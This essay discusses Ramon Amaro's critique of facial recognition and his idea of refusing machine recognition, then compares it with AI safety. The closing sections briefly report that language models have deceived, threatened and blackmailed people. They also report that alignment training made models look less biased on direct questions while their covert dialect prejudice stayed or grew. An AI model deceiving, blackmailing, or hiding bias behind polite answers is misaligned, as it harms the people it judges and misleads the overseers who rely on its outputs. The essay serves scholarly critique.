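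Others want to end the use of the technology altogether. In about 2020, the artist and scholar Hiba Ali dismissed large American companies' pauses in sales to police as public relations, since police already had the software. Ali called for a total ban, tied to the abolition of the police. The essay draws on Benjamin and on Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015), a history of the surveillance of Black people. One of its examples is a 1713 New York law that made enslaved people over 14 carry a lit lantern at night, which made them visible for the benefit of the people watching them.

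Amaro's own contribution is to ask how recognition affects the person recognised. In *As if*, Amaro asks whether a universal gaze would limit the self-determination of people with little or no desire for a machine to perceive them. Equalising error rates would not settle that question. Amaro also draws on Fanon to describe how a machine's failure to perceive someone can make them doubt themselves, a harm that none of these audits measures.

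But Amaro offers no way to tell whether a particular system is doing more harm than it did last year, whereas audits do. Audits led police chiefs to raise a threshold, if only for a month, and showed that at some settings Black women had a far higher false-match rate than Black men, which a general argument about blackness could not have revealed. Bans reduce exposure even when the software is accurate, though police can get around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Even so, a law can forbid scans that a person walking past a camera van has no practical way to refuse.

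## What does Amaro propose instead, and how does it differ from AI safety?

Amaro usually uses "refusal" to mean declining to seek recognition from a system on the system's own terms, rather than avoiding its cameras. A person could in principle refuse in this sense while being filmed. His proposal is mostly about how Black people might understand themselves when a machine misreads them, and only loosely about what anyone should build or ban.

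Amaro's central term is the Black technical object, which names the encounter between the Black person, whom colonial society has treated as an object, and a technical object such as a face detector. In the bleak version, the detector finds no face and the person takes this as another sign that they do not matter. Amaro asks what else the encounter could lead to.

### Refusing to be corrected

In *As if*, Amaro draws on *The Undercommons* (2013) by the theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, who imagine a Black studies that starts from the axiom "There's nothing wrong with blackness". Buolamwini would presumably agree, but she wanted the software fixed, while Amaro imagines someone who is indifferent to how the machine describes them and does not want to be "corrected". He also takes from Moten the idea of a right to refuse representation.

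Amaro's answer to the self-doubt that Fanon described is "a compassion for the self as already coherent", even as the machine gets that self wrong. "Coherent" is a surprising word to end on, since the essay attacks machines for their drive towards coherence. He seems to mean that a person doesn't need a detector to confirm that they exist, not that the person fits a category. He also says this self keeps changing, so it isn't coherent in the sense of being finished.

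This is humane and probably sound advice, but it also makes a psychological claim that needs evidence Amaro doesn't give, and Buolamwini's own story complicates that claim. She does seem to have kept her sense of herself in front of the mirror, but working out what was wrong with the software must have helped, and finding the fault in a machine may be one of the better ways to stop blaming yourself.

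Amaro goes further and treats machine learning's mistakes as useful. He argues in his thesis that its "capacity to fail" at predicting the future, together with its misreading of Black life, could at least distract a colonial way of thinking that is obsessed with truth. A misreading shows that the system's categories have not captured the person. That might be liberating to someone viewing an art project, but it is much harder to accept when police have handcuffed someone because of a false match. Amaro does not say which errors he has in mind.

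A more workable version comes from Ezekiel Dixon-Román, who writes about race and algorithms. *Haunting, Blackness, and Algorithmic Thought* (Dixon-Román and Amaro, 2021) discusses faces invented by a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The faces had blurred spots and mismatched accessories. Dixon-Román reads these glitches as places where the network failed to compress human variety into its model, and so as clues to the history behind it. He suggests reading systems this way before governments write them into policy, which sounds much like an audit. But image generators now make far fewer such mistakes, so a method that relies on visible glitches has less to work with each year, whether or not the history behind the images has changed.

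### Why race does not exhaust Black being

Amaro uses the work of Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, to explain how there can be more to a person than the category a machine assigns. Simondon started with individuation, the process by which a being takes form. He thought that other philosophers went wrong by starting with finished individuals and then asking what made them. His standard example is a crystal growing in a saturated solution. The solution is under tension, a seed sets off a change, and the crystal forms layer by layer at its edge. A living being also takes form by resolving tensions, but it never finishes, because each resolution leaves some potential for further change.

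Amaro applies this to race. He argues that if we begin with "the racialised individual", we have already mistaken one result of the process for the person. Racism is among the tensions through which a Black person takes form, and it may shape a great deal, but it does not determine everything the person can become. Simondon used the term "transindividual" for the connections individuals form with others as they develop. Amaro uses this idea to describe Black culture as something people make together, and he follows Moten in pointing to the barbershop, the beauty salon and the bookstore. On this view, a shared experience of discrimination does not fully explain what connects Black people.

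In both the thesis and the book, Amaro places Black being in a phase of existence "prior to the racialized body", which raises a difficulty. Keating (2025), in a review named after the book, *The Black Technical Object*, finds it unclear how to combine Fanon's account of how society produces racialised people with Simondon's account of a process that comes before any individual. Amaro has already argued, with Fanon, that colonial society defined blackness by contrast with whiteness, so it is unclear what would make a form of being Black if it exists before race.

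Amaro's best reply, I think — or rather, the best one open to him — is that "prior" does not mean earlier in time.

The process of becoming always contains more than race has made of it, and "Black" names what people have made together under the pressure of race. This reading fits the barbershop better than Amaro's talk of a return to blackness's "non essentialist origins" does. It also means that Black being depends on the history of race after all. Keating is sympathetic overall, and notes that the last part of the book treats the incompatibility between Black being and racialised being as a source of change.

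### Taking the machine apart

Amaro calls the method of his thesis reverse engineering, a term from engineering, his first profession. An engineer predicts what a product should do, then takes it apart and tests what it actually does. Amaro takes the sequence of opening, dissecting and rebuilding from a collection on reverse engineering that grew out of a 2012 symposium in Vienna.

Under the heading "Open and disassemble", Amaro mostly examines theory. He goes back through Fanon on sociogeny, Wynter on the making of "Man", the history of statistics, the workings of machine learning and Leibniz's calculus, looking in each for the "blueprint" by which colonial societies ordered people. He never takes apart a working system or runs one on test data, as an engineer would.

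"Rebuild" takes up about a page, compared with sixteen for the disassembly. In it Amaro asks readers to stop seeing humans and machines as master and slave. He is drawing on Hegel, who held that people become conscious of themselves by wanting recognition from others, and that the master gets it without giving it back. A person who no longer needs the machine's recognition has left that relationship. Amaro then suggests that neural networks might allow more plural kinds of representation, because the apparent categories in their output begin as something more fluid.

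There is a sound technical point here. Many networks turn a raw score z into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, which the thesis discusses:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of −0.04 gives 0.49, and a raw score of 0.04 gives 0.51. If the system's cutoff is 0.5, two people with almost identical scores receive opposite labels. The network computed only a small difference between them, and the cutoff turned it into two categories. But a continuous score can rank people just as harshly as a label can, so fluidity inside the network doesn't protect against racial ranking.

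Amaro does not reject machine learning itself. He writes in the thesis that it is not bound to current ideas of reality or their racial structures. A contents list for outtakes from a podcast interview, MACBA's *Son[i]a #293. Ramon Amaro Deleted scenes*, includes the "huge potential" of generative adversarial networks. In his 2025 interview with Design Academy Eindhoven, he called for both a right of refusal and "a right of communion" with AI, and said that designers should take what serves them and leave the rest. The thesis ends with "technoresistance", which he describes as neither refusal nor compliance. His "refusal" therefore applies to the demand to be recognised, and people remain free to use the tools.

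### The occupation at Goldsmiths

*Threshold Value*, written while Amaro taught at Goldsmiths, gives the most concrete case. Amaro writes that British universities increasingly model their students to predict recruitment, retention and satisfaction. A model might use past applicants' race, background and place of residence to estimate which new students will drop out. Suppose it gives one student a 62% chance of leaving and another 58%, and the university intervenes at 60%. The university will call in the first student and ignore the second, whose record becomes part of the "Othered data". In other cases, being on the wrong side of the threshold brings more attention, as with Prevent, the British counter-extremism programme, which Amaro says targets people for removal.

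Amaro ties such thresholds to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. This is too narrow, because ordinary classifiers, including the one in this example, also use thresholds. Universities are much more likely to use ordinary classifiers than reinforcement learning.

The university's measure of satisfaction does not capture the experience of racism. Amaro cites a 2019 Goldsmiths report by Sofia Akel, in which 26% of Black and minority ethnic students described overt racism from white students and staff. The same year, students from Goldsmiths Anti-Racist Action occupied Deptford Town Hall, the main administration building, for 137 days. They demanded compulsory anti-racist training for staff, money for reparative justice and public discussion of the campus's statues of slave owners and colonialists. They also shared food, exchanged books and ran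 their own workshops without a hierarchy. They left after senior managers met a series of their demands.

In Amaro's view, the students had stopped waiting for the university to define their wellbeing and had begun to look after it themselves. This is his clearest picture of what refusal might look like, but none of the demands he lists concerns data or algorithms. The students rejected the university's account of them while bargaining hard for its resources, including training and money. That combination seems sensible, though it is a less complete refusal than the one in *As if*.

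In the essay's other example of refusal, the students' union boycotted the National Student Survey, whose results feed into university rankings. Amaro calls this overfitting and underfitting, but those terms describe a model that follows its training data too closely or too loosely, and here the data were missing. The *Guardian*'s 2020 university guide filled the gaps with a university's previous performance on the measure and its remaining scores. In effect, earlier students' answers replaced those of students who had declined to respond. The guide left out a university only if more than 40% of its data were missing.

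This bears on the objections Marie Petersmann raises in "Refusing Algorithmic Recognition", a review of Amaro's book in the European Journal of International Law (2024). Petersmann asks how people can keep their data out of such systems, and whether refusal puts too much of the burden on the people racism harms, who must resist both the system and the feeling of inferiority it produces.

Amaro concedes much of the first point. He writes in the thesis that Black people keep the right to dictate the terms on which their data enter a machine, but admits that this does not work "functionally", because data collection is too powerful and widespread. This leaves only room for expression and new meaning. The occupation partly answers the objection about the burden, since a group can share the work of refusing. But 137 days in a town hall is still a lot of unpaid work, and the boycott shows that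 an institution can make up for withheld data unless very many people withhold it. Petersmann's objections seem right about practical protection, but they do less to weaken Amaro's claim that people can refuse to see themselves as the machine classifies them.

### How this differs from AI safety

AI safety is the effort to stop advanced AI from doing serious harm, especially harm that comes from AI pursuing goals people did not intend and cannot correct. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares compared the danger to scientists breeding highly intelligent razor crabs and planning to put them in control of robots, factories and weapons, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026).

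Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Amaro appears to have published nothing on alignment or existential risk by name, so any comparison has to be inferred from what he says about technology more generally. His 2021 exchange with Dixon-Román comes closest to these subjects.

There Amaro objects to treating technology as an outside threat to an otherwise fair human society. Following Simondon, he compares hostility towards machines to xenophobia and says that technical reality is human reality turned into ones and zeros. The razor crabs illustrate his objection, since they are about as foreign as a creature can be. He made a related point in conversation with the artist Lawrence Lek at Tate Modern, in a season partly funded by the AI company Anthropic. In Right Click Save's *The artist imagines AI futures defined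 by empathy with Ramon Amaro*, he contrasts Lek's stories with the idea that machine sentience will look like the Terminator, and asks what would follow if people felt empathy for AI, which has inherited human anxiety and the drive to optimise.

A safety researcher can accept Amaro's premise that AI is entirely human and still be worried. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, connect reports of deception, threats and blackmail by language models with patterns of human interaction the models have learned. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, not the possibility that a "rogue" system escapes control. If AI inherits human history, it inherits conquest and slavery too. Amaro's premise is therefore a poor reason for calm, and arguably a reason to be more careful about how much power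 such a system gets.

Amaro also doubts that anyone has seen a concrete example of a shared sense of value, let alone knows how to express one in a machine. This is a serious problem for any plan to give AI "human values". The usual reply is that a more modest goal is enough, because people who disagree about almost everything still mostly want to stay alive, and a system that accepts correction does not need a complete theory of the good. But someone has to do the correcting. A facial recognition system that does exactly what the police intend is aligned with the police, which does little to protect a person they stop too often. The reply therefore doesn't answer Amaro's question about who sets the terms, although this doesn't show that preventing a catastrophe is pointless.

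Some arguments in AI safety resemble Amaro's worry that repairing a system helps to extend it. Nielsen warns that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Some safety advocates want to stop the technology rather than repair it. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* describes how the researcher David Krueger, who helped set up a British government institute on AI risk, now campaigns for an end to the race to superintelligence, enforced mostly by governments. Amaro might well share Krueger's anger about who decides, since he has complained that "a very small group of people" chose artificial general intelligence as humanity's direction. But Amaro would probably be warier of handing enforcement to the state, given what he writes about the police.

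### Does human feedback remove bias or hide it?

Researchers can test Amaro's remaining doubt about whether engineers can cleanse technology of human bias. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short, matching texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. The models linked the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary murder trial, given only the defendant's dialect, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Training on human feedback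 improved the models' answers to direct questions about Black people, which were mostly favourable, but did not remove the dialect prejudice.

Those models are now old, and they differed in more than their feedback training. Lihao Sun and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Aligned but Blind* (2025) by testing aligned models against their unaligned counterparts. Alignment made the models look less biased when asked directly but increased their bias in word-association tests. The aligned models were less likely to represent race internally when a prompt was ambiguous, so their safeguards probably never activated.

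Another 2025 study, by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, tested how language models judge speakers of German dialects. The models associated them with negative traits too, and naming the group produced more bias than using the dialect. One plausible explanation is that feedback training suppresses the prejudices its designers thought to look for, chiefly American racism and not contempt for Bavarian speakers.

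All this supports Amaro against the view that polite answers prove a model is fair. It gives less support to refusal. A language model may judge people who write to it in African American English by their dialect, even though they have not asked it to recognise their race. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the bias fell when the researchers made the models more aware of race.
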